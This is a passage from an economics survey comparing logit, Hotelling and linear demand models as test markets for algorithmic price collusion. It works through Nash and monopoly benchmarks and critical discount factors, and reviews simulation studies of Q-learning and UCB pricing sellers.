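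Anderson calls competition "global" when every product is an equally close substitute for every other, in contrast to local competition, where each product has only a few close rivals. This distinction disappears in a duopoly because each seller has only one rival. If the two products are also symmetric, assuming equal substitutability can no longer misrepresent which competitor a customer would prefer.

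Because the outside good is a third option, logit demand still restricts substitution. Market shares alone determine how many lost customers go to the rival and how many stop buying. The logit formula cannot represent a market in which 6 percent of potential buyers stay out, but half of those who leave A because of a price rise would buy neither product. This restriction affects the benchmark for full collusion, since the monopoly price depends on how many buyers leave the market.

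The problem is much more serious with several products, because every seller added to a logit market is an equally distant rival, so an experimenter cannot study a market where two brands compete closely and a third serves a niche. Anderson and de Palma (1992), in *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*, nevertheless defend the model as flexible, tractable and intuitively sound for markets with a few competing sellers. Sándor considers the simple logit less relevant to empirical work because its substitution patterns are restrictive, but useful for illustrating methods.

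This weakens an argument for using logit in pricing simulations. Calvano and colleagues justified their choice partly by the model's record in empirical research, but much of that research uses versions of logit that relax the independence property, so the record supports the broader family of models more than its simplest version.

### Nested and mixed logit

Nested logit sorts the options into groups, called nests, and allows a buyer's tastes for options in the same nest to be similar. It is as if the buyer first chooses between a bicycle and a pony and then, after choosing a bicycle, picks its colour. A parameter σ between 0 and 1 measures how similar tastes within a nest are. When σ is 0, the model is ordinary logit. As σ approaches 1, the two bicycles count almost as one option, and the pony keeps its half of the buyers.

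The natural arrangement in a duopoly is to put both products in one nest and the outside good in another. This separates how easily buyers switch between the sellers from how easily they leave the market, two effects that μ combines in ordinary logit. With shares held at their Nash values in the standard market, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 increases the diversion ratio from 0.89 to 0.94, so about 6 of every 100 lost customers leave the market instead of 11. But the researcher has to choose one more parameter.

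Nested logit still requires the modeller to decide in advance which products belong together. *The Inverse Product Differentiation Logit Model* (Fosgerau, Monardo and de Palma, 2023) generalises nested logit so that products can be grouped by several characteristics at once, such as brand and type. The model also allows some products to be complements, so that a lower price for one raises sales of the other.

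Mixed logit divides the buyers instead of the products. Each group follows an ordinary logit formula with its own tastes, and total demand is the average over the groups. Suppose half the population favours the first bicycle over the pony by nine to one and the other half favours the pony by nine to one, so each option gets 50 percent overall. When the second bicycle arrives, the pony's share falls from 10 to 5 percent in the first group and from 90 to 82 percent in the second. Its overall share is then about 44 percent, compared with 33 percent under ordinary logit. The independence property holds within each group but not for the market as a whole.

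McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that, with enough variety among buyers, mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. That flexibility makes it attractive for real data, but using it to test pricing algorithms means justifying many more parameters and usually running a simulation to calculate demand.

### When there is only one Nash price

Measuring a profit gain requires a single competitive benchmark. If a market had two Nash prices, an algorithm could settle at the higher one without colluding. A market with ordinary logit demand cannot have two Nash equilibria if sellers may choose any price and unit costs are constant. Economists first proved this for firms with one product each, and Sándor extended the proof to firms with several different products. The only further condition is that a product's share falls when its price rises. *On the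 Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (Morrow and Skerlos, 2010) proves that an equilibrium exists under more general assumptions about how price affects utility.

The richer models need more conditions. *Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting* (2021) cites a proof by Gallego and Wang that nested logit has a unique equilibrium under mild conditions when all buyers belong to one population. For mixed logit with one product per firm, *Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand Functions* shows that an equilibrium exists if each firm would attract less than half of the potential customers in every group of buyers when it charges a particular price that no rational firm would exceed. A somewhat stronger version of this condition guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. In its 2021 survey of the literature, *Stable allocations*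 listed general choice models with varied buyers and multi-product firms as an open case.

Nisan and Zerah prove that in the symmetric logit duopoly, on a finite grid that spans the Nash price, only prices within two grid steps of it can survive repeated deletion of dominated prices. A price is dominated if another available price earns more against every rival price not yet deleted. This result is stronger than uniqueness of the equilibrium. The 15-price grid that Calvano and colleagues used has steps of about 0.039, so at most its four lowest prices survive, from 1.428 to 1.544. If two algorithms settle at 1.70 in this market, neither rounding nor a second one-shot equilibrium can explain it. Either the algorithms take future profits into account, or they have failed to learn which prices earn the most.

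## Hotelling demand: buyers spread along a line between two sellers

The logit model gives every buyer a separate random taste for each product. The American economist Harold Hotelling had described differentiation more simply in 1929, with one number per buyer. Buyers live evenly spread along a street of length 1, with seller A at one end (position 0) and seller B at the other (position 1). Each buyer wants a single unit and pays a transport cost of t per unit of distance. A buyer at position x who buys from A is left with a surplus of

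v − p_A − tx,

where v is the valuation, the most that anyone would pay for the product at their own door. Buying from B leaves v − p_B − t(1 − x).

Chen, Qin and Wang (2014) note in *Quantization of the Location Stage of Hotelling Model* that Hotelling himself allowed a figurative reading of the street, in which position stands for a characteristic of the product. The line might run from the sweetest cider to the driest, with each buyer at the point they like best. The transport cost then becomes the mismatch cost described earlier, as Roncoroni and Medo (2016) explain in *Spatial firm competition in two dimensions with linear transportation costs*. This reading is the relevant one for online shops, because distance seldom matters there.

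The parameter t plays roughly the same role as μ in the logit model, since a higher value makes buyers harder to lure away. But a logit buyer may like both products a great deal, or neither, while a buyer on the Hotelling line who is close to one seller is necessarily far from the other.

### The indifferent buyer and the Nash price

Somewhere on the line there is a buyer who gets the same surplus from either seller. Setting the two surpluses equal gives this buyer's position:

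x = 1/2 + (p_B − p_A)/(2t).

Everyone to the left of x buys from A and everyone to the right buys from B, so x is also A's market share. If t = 1 and A is cheaper by 0.10, A sells to 55 percent of buyers. The valuation v is not in the formula because it adds the same amount to both surpluses.

With a unit cost of c, A's profit is (p_A − c) × x. Raising the price by a small amount gains x on existing sales and loses the margin on the buyers who switch, who number 1/(2t) per unit of price. These balance when

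p_A = (p_B + c + t)/2.

This best response has a slope of 1/2, so if one seller cuts its price by 0.10, the other's best response is to cut by 0.05, whatever the starting prices. The corresponding slope in the standard logit market was 0.42 at the Nash price. Since B's best response has the same form, setting the two prices equal gives a Nash price of c + t, at which each seller has half the market and earns t/2.

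### How much buyers must value the product

The calculation so far assumes that everybody buys, in which case economists call the market covered. This holds only if the buyer in the middle, who travels furthest, still gains from buying. At the Nash price that buyer's surplus is v − (c + t) − t/2, so the formula is valid only if

v ≥ c + 1.5t.

The monopoly price also depends on the middle buyer. As long as everyone buys, two sellers who raise their prices together lose no customers, so their joint profit rises until the middle buyer has no surplus left, at a price of v − t/2. Raising prices further would lose buyers in the middle of the line, which is unprofitable whenever v is at least c + t. Charging two different prices doesn't help, because it only sends some buyers to the more distant seller.

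The Hotelling market is a useful test of whether algorithms collude only if buyers' valuation v is above c + 1.5t. When v is below c + t, each seller serves only the buyers near its own end and the two never compete. When v is between c + t and c + 1.5t, v − t/2 is already a Nash price, because a seller that cuts its price wins too few of its rival's customers to benefit, and one that raises its price loses too many of its own. In both cases the sellers can reach the joint maximum without colluding, and the denominator of profit gain is zero.

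At the other extreme, Roncoroni and Medo's buyers will pay any price, which leaves their market without a monopoly benchmark.

### The numbers used in simulations

*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a valuation of 1.75, a transport cost of 1 and no production cost, following an earlier calibration by Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas. The valuation is only 0.25 above the minimum of 1.5. The Nash price is 1.00 and the monopoly price is 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25, so the range from competition to full collusion is a quarter of the transport cost.

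| | Seller's price | Seller's share | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Best deviation, rival at 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.547 |

Collusion raises profit by 25 percent, but the best undercut from the monopoly price raises it only about 1 percent further, compared with 22 percent in the standard logit market. A seller that cut all the way to the Nash price would earn 1.00 × 0.625 = 0.625, the same as before the cut. If an experiment allowed only the two benchmark prices, 1.00 and 1.25, a seller would therefore gain nothing by undercutting.

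Price gain and profit gain are equal in this market if both sellers charge the same price between the benchmarks, since each then earns half that price. If the sellers charge different prices, the two gains differ. For example, with one seller at 1.00 and the other at 1.25, the average price gain is 0.5 but the average profit gain is 0.375.

#### A limit that the demand formula leaves out

The monopoly price of 1.25 exists only because buyers can refuse to buy, but the formula for the indifferent buyer omits that option. If both sellers charge 1.50, only buyers within a distance of 0.25 of a seller would want the product, so each seller should sell 0.25 units and earn 0.375. The formula instead gives each seller half the market and a profit of 0.75.

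Sravon and colleagues' published demand equations don't give buyers the option of buying nothing, and two of their four algorithms may choose any price up to 2. If both sellers charged 1.50, a program that applied those equations literally would calculate a profit gain of 2 for each instead of the correct −1. Anyone who builds a Hotelling market should either cap prices at v − t/2 or check each buyer's surplus before counting a sale.

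### One parameter decides how tempting undercutting is

The critical discount factor has a simple form here. Take a production cost of zero and write M for the monopoly price. Colluding sellers earn M/2 each, and after a breakdown they earn t/2. The best reply to a rival at M is (M + t)/2, which wins a share of (M + t)/(4t) and so earns (M + t)²/(8t). The gain from undercutting is then

(M + t)²/(8t) − M/2 = (M − t)²/(8t),

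and the later drop from the deviation profit to the Nash profit is

(M + t)²/(8t) − t/2 = (M − t)(M + 3t)/(8t).

Dividing the first by the second gives a critical discount factor of

(M − t)/(M + 3t).

With M = 1.25 and t = 1, the critical discount factor is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, so sellers who valued next period's profit at a tenth of today's could sustain the monopoly price. The formula holds for M between t and 3t. At higher monopoly prices, a seller that undercuts earns most by charging just under M − t and taking the entire market, and the critical discount factor becomes (M − 2t)/(2M − 3t). The next table keeps t at 1 and the cost at 0.

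| Valuation | Monopoly price | Best deviation price | Gain from undercutting | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 4% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 22% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4.50 | just under 3.50 | 56% | 0.42 |

The Nash price is 1.00 in every row because valuation does not affect competition in a covered market. Valuation does determine how much sellers can gain by colluding and how much each can gain by cheating. As valuation grows, the critical discount factor approaches 1/2, its value for identical products, because a transport cost of 1 hardly matters when the price is 50.

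All of these thresholds are far below the usual discount factor of 0.95, but the size of the temptation to undercut still matters because learning algorithms make mistakes. In a covered Hotelling market, a seller whose price differs from its best reply by d loses only d²/(2t). At the usual calibration, a seller that failed to undercut a rival's price of 1.25 would forgo 0.008 per period, and it would have to detect that difference while the rival was still trying other prices. High prices at a valuation of 1.75 are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the experimenter also finds that sellers punish undercutting. A valuation of 3 would be a more demanding test, with about the same temptation to undercut as in the standard logit market.

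### What full coverage implies

In a covered market, higher prices move money from buyers to sellers without reducing total sales. Every customer who leaves one seller goes to the other, so the diversion ratio is 1, compared with 0.89 at the Nash price in the standard logit market. At the usual calibration, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price cuts buyers' total surplus from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the sellers' joint profit by the same 0.25. Unlike a logit test, a Hotelling test can't show the harm done when high prices make some people stop buying.

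The diversion ratio stays at 1 up to the monopoly price and then drops to 0. If both sellers charge 1.25 and A raises its price slightly, A loses the buyers just to its side of the middle, who buy nothing because B is too far away to be worth the trip. A also loses these buyers twice as fast as it would lose customers to B at lower prices. Logit demand has no such kink, since its diversion ratio declines gradually as prices rise.

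The Nash price is c + t, so if both sellers' costs rise by 0.10, it rises by the full 0.10. The monopoly price, v − t/2, doesn't depend on cost and so doesn't change. At the usual calibration, this shrinks the gap between the two benchmarks from 0.25 to 0.15. If only one seller's cost rises by 0.10, its own Nash price rises by 0.067 and its rival's by 0.033.

Full coverage is a realistic assumption for drivers who have to fill up at one of two petrol stations, at least in the short run. It is a poor assumption for hotel rooms or cinema tickets, which many people will do without if the price is too high.

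### Why the sellers stay at the ends

Hotelling was also interested in where sellers would choose to locate. In the original model the two firms first pick their locations and then set prices. Chen and colleagues work through this version, with A at a distance a from the left end, B at a distance b from the right end and no production costs. On a line of length 1 the Nash prices are

p_A = t(1 + (a − b)/3) and p_B = t(1 − (a − b)/3).

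A's profit rises with a, so A gains by moving towards B, and the same is true in reverse for B. Hotelling concluded that competitors tend to end up close together, which economists later called the principle of minimum differentiation.

The argument fails when the sellers are close together, because the prices in the formula are then no longer an equilibrium. Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed this in 1979. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, also credit William Vickrey with noticing it independently in 1964.

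With seller A at 0.4, seller B at 0.6 and t = 1, the formula gives a price of 1.00 and a profit of 0.5 each. Every buyer to the right of B is exactly 0.2 further from A than from B, so if A undercuts B by slightly more than 0.2, all of them switch at once, and they make up 40 percent of the market. A can therefore charge just under 0.80, sell to every buyer and earn nearly 0.80. But B won't stay at 1.00 if it sells nothing, and once prices have fallen far enough, a seller earns more by raising its price again and serving the buyers on its own side, so no pair of fixed prices is stable.

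The same calculation shows how far apart the sellers must be for a Nash price to exist. If each is a distance a from its own end, A can take the whole market at a price just below 2at, and this earns more than the ordinary profit of t/2 whenever a is more than 1/4. Symmetrically placed sellers therefore have a Nash price only if each is within 1/4 of its own end. When a is 0, A would have to cut its price to zero to take the whole market.

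Roncoroni and Medo simulated a market without an equilibrium, using two sellers on a square instead of a line. The sellers took turns setting the price that earned the most against the rival's current price. With one seller at the edge of the square and the other 0.2 away, neither could gain from a small price change when the edge seller charged about 0.12 and the other about 0.24. The edge seller earned 0.036 at those prices, but it could take every customer and earn 0.04 by dropping its price to 0.04. Prices never settled. They rose slowly for several turns until the edge seller cut its price sharply, then started rising again.

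It would be hard to test for collusion in this market. A long price climb followed by a sudden cut looks much like a cartel that breaks down and recovers, even though these sellers consider only their profit in the current turn. An experimenter also could not calculate a profit gain, because there is no Nash price to use as a baseline.

The best-known repair to the model makes the transport cost rise with the square of distance. Buyers behind the rival then differ in how much they prefer it, so they switch one after another instead of all together. Roncoroni and Medo report that among costs that grow as a power of distance, only quadratic costs guarantee a price equilibrium wherever the sellers stand. Quadratic costs also reverse Hotelling's conclusion, since sellers now want to be as far apart as possible. Xefteris defends Hotelling's original claim in *Hotelling was Right*, proving that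 the original two-stage game, with linear costs, does have an equilibrium in which both sellers choose the same location. That result doesn't supply the missing fixed prices for sellers who are close together but not at the same location.

Test markets avoid this problem by fixing the sellers at the two ends. Linear and quadratic transport costs then produce the same demand formula and the same Nash price, because the difference in transport cost between the two sellers is t(2x − 1) in both cases. Only the monopoly price changes, because the middle buyer's transport cost is t/4 under quadratic costs instead of t/2. At the usual calibration, this would raise the monopoly price from 1.25 to 1.50.

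### Pricing algorithms on the Hotelling line

Few researchers have tested pricing algorithms with Hotelling demand, and most of those who did changed the model. The plain duopoly with fixed sellers appears mainly as one of three markets in the comparisons by Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas and by Sravon and colleagues.

In the study of competing platforms mentioned earlier, Q-learning platforms that could not react to past prices mostly ended close to the competitive benchmark. When they could react, profits were generally higher, and if one platform cut its price, its rival did too. This suggests that memory matters on a Hotelling line, as expected if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. The result is hard to apply to ordinary sellers, however, because each group of a platform's users cares about the size of the other group.

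Porto (2022), in *Q-Learning algorithms in a hotelling model*, lets two Q-learning sellers choose their positions as well as their prices. In most runs, the sellers learned not to differentiate their products but still charged a supracompetitive price. When one deviated, the other punished it. These results held when Porto gave the sellers more options and when changing position cost money. The punishment justifies Porto's description of the price as collusive in the working-paper version of the study.

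Giving up differentiation exposes sellers to more competition, but it can help them keep prices high because sellers in the same spot can punish each other much more severely. If they fall back on one-shot competition, the price drops to cost and both earn nothing, while sellers at opposite ends would still earn t/2 each. However, identical positions also make undercutting more tempting, and they aren't the most profitable choice for a cartel. Where a valuation v limits the price, sellers at the quarter points could charge v − t/4, since no buyer would be more than a quarter of the line away, whereas two sellers in the centre could charge only v − t/2. Porto's sellers therefore seem to have found a way to keep prices up without finding the most profitable positions.

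*Nash Q-Learning Agents in Hotelling's Model* reports similar positions but very different prices. Its sellers use a variant of Q-learning in which each estimates the value of the next period by assuming that both will play a Nash equilibrium. Sellers that put enough weight on future profits made similar products and fought a price war to drive each other out of the market, even though transport costs were quadratic, which in theory leads sellers to move as far apart as possible. Patience makes collusion easier to sustain in the models discussed so far, but here it made the sellers more aggressive, presumably because a seller that eliminates its rival keeps all the later profits.

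The two studies use different algorithms and different markets, so it is unclear which difference turned high prices into a price war. Both show that letting sellers choose their positions matters a great deal, because the sellers abandoned the differentiation that is built into a test market with sellers fixed at the ends of the line. *Pricing and Positioning of Horizontally Differentiated Products with Incomplete Demand Information* (2024) develops an algorithm that learns good prices and product positions from sales data under Hotelling demand, but its market has only one seller, so there is no rival to compete or collude with.

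## Linear demand: sales fall in a straight line with price

In the logit and Hotelling models, each buyer takes one unit or none. Economists usually derive linear demand from a single representative buyer who purchases some of both products and values each extra unit less than the one before. If q_A and q_B are the quantities, the buyer's utility in money is

U = q_A + q_B − ½(q_A² + 2d·q_A·q_B + q_B²) + m,

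where m is the money left for everything else. The number d measures substitutability. At d = 0 the products have nothing to do with each other, and at d = 1 they are identical. This quadratic form is best known from Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*.

The buyer keeps buying A until the last unit is worth no more than its price, which happens when

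p_A = 1 − q_A − d·q_B.

Each unit of B in the shopping basket therefore lowers the value of another unit of A by d. Solving this equation together with its twin for B gives A's sales:

q_A = (1 − d − p_A + d·p_B) / (1 − d²).

For every unit that A loses by raising its price, B gains d units, so the diversion ratio is d. This ratio is the same at all prices as long as both sellers have customers. If d is 0.25 and A loses 100 units, 25 go to B and the buyer goes without the other 75. In the standard logit market, 89 of 100 lost customers went to the rival at the Nash price, and in a covered Hotelling market all of them did.

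The small market in the first section, where sales were 10 − 2p + p′, belongs to the same family. Its diversion ratio is one half, so d is 0.5. Only the units of price and quantity differ.

### The Nash and monopoly prices

With a unit cost of c, seller A's profit is (p_A − c)q_A, and its most profitable price is

p_A = (1 − d + c + d·p_B)/2.

The best response therefore has a slope of d/2. If both sellers follow it, they arrive at a Nash price of

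(1 − d + c)/(2 − d).

If the two sellers charge the same price p, each sells (1 − p)/(1 + d), and their joint profit peaks at a monopoly price of (1 + c)/2, which does not depend on the substitutability d. As d rises from 0 to 1, the Nash price falls from the monopoly price to the cost c. For a given c, d therefore determines how far collusion can raise the price.

When both sellers' costs rise slightly, the Nash price rises by 1/(2 − d) times the cost increase and the monopoly price by half of it. At d = 0.25, the Nash price rises by 0.57 times the cost increase, only a little more than the monopoly price. In the other two models, a cost increase raises the Nash price much more than the monopoly price.

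### A market where collusion hardly pays

In their comparison, Sravon and colleagues set d to 0.25 and the cost to 0 for the linear market. The table shows what follows from these values.

| | Seller's price | Seller's sales | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.1959 | 0.1959 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
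| Best deviation, rival at 0.500 | 0.4375 | 0.467 | 0.2042 | 0.1917 |

Full collusion raises profit by only 2 percent, compared with 25 percent in the usual Hotelling market and about 50 percent in the standard logit market. With a diversion ratio of one quarter, the sellers are close to being two separate monopolists, and each charges nearly the monopoly price even without colluding.

Buyers would still notice a move from the Nash price to the monopoly price, which is 17 percent higher. The move reduces buyer surplus by 0.061, while the two sellers together gain 0.008.

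Small changes in profit cause large changes in profit gain, because its denominator is only 0.0041. If both sellers overshoot the monopoly price and charge 0.60, each earns 0.192, which is 2 percent below the Nash profit. Profit gain is then −0.96, while price gain is 2.4. An average of profit gains over many runs can therefore be close to zero, or negative, even though prices are high.

The incentive to undercut is just as weak. A seller that keeps its price at 0.50 when its rival does the same gives up only 0.0042 in profit per period, which a learning algorithm can easily miss. The best-response slope is only 0.125, so a seller has almost no reason to react to its rival. If the rival cuts its price by 0.10, the most profitable reply is a cut of about 0.01. A much larger reaction by a seller starting at the Nash price would therefore be hard to explain as ordinary competition.

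#### The same market with closer substitutes

In this model, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price multiplies profit by

R = 1 + d²/(4(1 − d)),

and undercutting the monopoly price multiplies it by R once more. The critical discount factor is then (R² − R)/(R² − 1), which simplifies to R/(R + 1). At d = 0.25, R is 1.021 and the critical discount factor is 0.505. Cost does not enter, because it scales all three profits equally.

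| d | Nash price | Gain from collusion | Gain from undercutting | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 2% | 2% | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.231 | 41% | 41% | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.091 | 203% | 88% | 0.57 |

The monopoly price is 0.50 in every row. At d = 0.7 the sellers have much to gain from collusion and an equally strong reason to cheat, so it is a much better test than d = 0.25. The critical discount factor differs little between the two, rising from 0.505 at d = 0.25 to 0.58 at d = 0.7, and the discount factor usually given to simulated sellers, 0.95, is well above both.

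#### When undercutting takes all the rival's sales

The two gains differ in the last row because the straight-line formula gives B negative sales there and so overstates A's profit. If B charges 0.50 and A replies with its best price, the formula makes B's sales proportional to 2 − 2d − d², which is negative once d exceeds √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

The deviating seller should instead charge 1 − 1/(2d), the highest price that still leaves its rival with no sales. At d = 0.9 this price is 0.444, and the seller earns a profit of 0.247. The uncorrected formula would give a profit of 0.398 and a critical discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.57.

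A simulation needs the same correction at any d if its algorithms can choose high prices. At d = 0.25, a seller whose rival charges 0.40 has no sales left at a price of 0.85. Above that price, the program has to set the seller's sales to zero and the rival's sales to 1 minus the rival's price.

### Do close substitutes make collusion easier?

With the correction in place, the critical discount factor is 1/2 for unrelated products, rises to 0.60 at d = 0.73 and falls back to 1/2 for identical ones. *Cartel stability and product differentiation* (Ross, 1992) derives this pattern for price-setting sellers. Up to d = 0.73, closer substitutes increase the temptation to undercut faster than the loss from punishment. Past that point, an undercutting seller already takes the whole market, while Nash profit continues to fall towards zero.

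The logit market in the third section showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest threshold at a middle level of differentiation. On the Hotelling line, the threshold rose steadily as the mismatch cost shrank relative to the buyers' valuation. So even the direction of the effect differs across the three models. However, in logit and Hotelling, the parameter that governs differentiation also changes how buyers value the outside good or how high the monopoly price can go.

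Whether sellers set prices or quantities also affects how easily they can collude. Deneckere (1983), in *Duopoly supergames with product differentiation*, found that price-setting sellers can sustain more collusion than quantity-setting ones if their products are very close substitutes, and less if they are moderate or poor substitutes. Using the quadratic utility above, Lambertini's *Exogenous Product Differentiation and the Stability of Collusion* found that the ranking switches at d = 0.96. For almost the whole range of d, collusion is therefore harder to sustain in a simulation where sellers set prices. Singh and Vives showed that sellers of substitutes would rather commit to a quantity than to a price, whatever the rival does.

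The effect of product substitutability on collusion can depend on the shape of the demand curve. Tyagi (1999), in *On the relationship between product substitutability and tacit collusion*, studied quantity-setting firms with a general demand function. Closer substitutes made collusion harder with linear and concave demand, but could make it either harder or easier with convex demand, where sales respond less and less as the price rises. Tyagi recommended judging markets case by case.

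*On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2026) reports that closer substitutes always make collusion harder when demand has a constant elasticity, whether firms set prices or quantities. This conclusion calls for some caution because the paper's Nash price ignores a firm's own effect on the overall price level, which is a poor approximation with only two firms. This is probably why the paper's collusion thresholds approach 1, rather than the standard 1/2, when firms set prices and their products are nearly identical.

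These calculations all assume that sellers will collude for any gain. Klein and Schinkel, in *Cartel Stability by a Margin*, assume instead that firms want a margin wide enough to cover the costs and legal risks of a cartel. Under that assumption, less differentiation makes cartels more stable. In the linear market, for example, managers would be unlikely to risk a fine for the 2 percent profit gain at d = 0.25 but might for the 41 percent gain at d = 0.7. Software that only maximises profit doesn't account for these costs and risks, so a simulation with a low d can produce collusion that no firm would have bothered to organise.

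### Identical products and alternating moves

Some well-known experiments with "linear demand" use a different market. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein 2018, published in a journal in 2021), the products are identical and the cheaper seller serves everyone. Only total demand is linear, with buyers taking 1 − p units when the lowest price is p. Sellers with equal prices split the sales, and there are no production costs. The monopoly price is again 0.50, and each seller earns 0.125 when both charge it.

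The sellers also take turns, as in the early simulations described in the second section, and each reacts only to its rival's current price. Klein thought taking turns was more realistic than simultaneous pricing, since two programs will rarely update at the same instant. This setup also keeps the learning problem small, because with seven prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, each Q-table has 49 cells, compared with 3,375 in the logit experiment by Calvano and colleagues. After each move, the algorithm adds up its profit in that period, its discounted profit once the rival has responded, and the highest estimated value for its next turn.

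#### A cycle as the competitive benchmark

In a single round, prices of 0 and 1/6 are both Nash prices on this grid. Klein chose a higher benchmark because patient sellers who take turns would not stay at such low prices. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had shown in 1988 that the turn-taking game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both sellers hold a fixed price, and a cut starts a temporary price war. In the other, they undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply, a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle.

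Klein used the most competitive such cycle. One seller raises its price to 2/3, and the sellers then take turns cutting the price to 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, after which the cycle restarts. Their joint profits over the five periods are 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0. The first is zero because the rival's price is still 0 in that period. The average is 0.122, or 0.061 for each seller.

#### What the algorithms learned

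Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. Random pricing fell from 100 percent of choices at the start to 0.1 percent halfway through. In 667 runs, the sellers ended at a fixed price above the benchmark, and neither could have done better given the other's strategy. In 241 of these, they charged the monopoly price. Most of the remaining runs ended in cycles.

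Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in the 241 monopoly runs. The rival responded, prices fell further, and the seller that had cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained. Prices returned to 0.50 within a few periods. This response to the cut, together with the check that neither seller could improve on its strategy, is fairly strong evidence of collusion in the strict sense. Varying the discount factor gave further support, because sellers that gave little weight to the future consistently learned the one-shot Nash outcome. At discount factors very close to 1, though, learning failed and profits collapsed.

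The fixed prices depended on the short price list. With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in an equilibrium, and most ended in Edgeworth cycles, with many small price cuts and occasional large jumps. Average profit remained above the benchmark, but the sellers shared it unequally because the same one always made the costly jump back up. The other waited and earned about as much as under full collusion, sometimes more. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, both sellers randomise whether to jump. Q-learning can't learn to do that because it picks one price in each situation once exploration ends.

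These cycles do not meet Klein's test for a collusive equilibrium, because the seller that keeps raising its price sharply could have earned more by changing its strategy. An outside observer might see them as vigorous competition, since prices fall most of the time. Petrol prices in several countries follow a similar pattern.

Taking turns to set prices may itself help sellers coordinate. Klein points out that this kind of collusion would disappear if both sellers had to update simultaneously and could not react to past prices. Strict turn-taking is also a special case. Conjeaud and colleagues found that the effect of random repricing times on collusion depends on what sellers know about their rival's earlier prices.

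#### What the averages concealed

Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026) reruns the seven-price experiment 1,000 times and uses cluster analysis to group similar runs. Average profit was 0.109, about three-quarters of the way from Klein's benchmark to the monopoly profit, but this average combines several quite different outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Profit per seller |
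|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Cycles | 29.5% | 0.094 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Fixed price of 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |

The most common result was a stable price well below the monopoly level. A few pairs of sellers got stuck above the monopoly level, at a price where both would have earned more by charging less. Siegieda warns that the cycles are deceptive, because prices change constantly while their average is close to the monopoly price. But that average includes both sellers' prices, and buyers in this market purchase only from the cheaper seller. The lower of the two prices averaged 0.30 in the cycles, slightly less than in the runs that settled at 1/3.

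Siegieda also gave the sellers unequal memories. When one seller remembered its own last price as well as its rival's, 51 percent of runs reached the monopoly price and 5 percent ended in cycles. In those cycles, the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 and its rival earned 0.059. When one seller could not see its rival's price, 74 percent of runs settled at 1/6 and none ended in cycles.

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion, but the second experiment does not support this. A price of 1/6 is a one-shot Nash price on this grid, so most of those runs were competitive by the ordinary standard. The paper counts this price as supracompetitive only because it earns 0.069, slightly more than the 0.061 in Klein's cycle. Siegieda also writes that prices were higher in this experiment than in the baseline, but the paper's tables imply an average of about 0.23, compared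 with 0.42 in the baseline.

Ballestero (2021) added fluctuating production costs to Klein's alternating-move model and found that Q-learning sellers still reached supracompetitive prices.

### Sellers that ignore each other

Klein's algorithms react to each other's prices, but many real pricing programs may not. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. They therefore studied two sellers that each behave like a monopolist, testing prices and recording their own profits while ignoring the rival.

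In this market, two sellers offer differentiated products and set prices simultaneously. Each seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's, and production costs are zero. The diversion ratio is 2/3, the Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Full collusion would raise each seller's profit by a third, from 0.144 to 0.192, a far larger gain than at d = 0.25.

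The algorithm, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), gives each price a score equal to

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the current period and n is how often the seller has already tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is large for prices with few trials, so the seller returns to them from time to time. Hansen and colleagues used a refined version in which the bonus also depends on how much profits have varied. Their sellers chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 for two million periods.

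#### Noise decides the outcome

A seller sees its profit plus a random error. Hansen and colleagues varied the maximum error from 0.1 to 10 in either direction. When the errors were large, long-run prices were indistinguishable from the Nash price of 0.40. Prices rose as the errors shrank, and with the smallest errors they were indistinguishable from the monopoly price of 0.80. A single firm that owned both products found the 0.80 price at every error size, so the algorithm worked as intended.

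The two-price market from the first section helps explain why better information leads sellers away from competition. There, each seller earned 20 if both charged 5 and 18 if both charged 4. If one charged 4 and the other charged 5, the cheaper seller earned 21 and its rival earned 16. Suppose there is no noise and each seller begins by trying both prices once.

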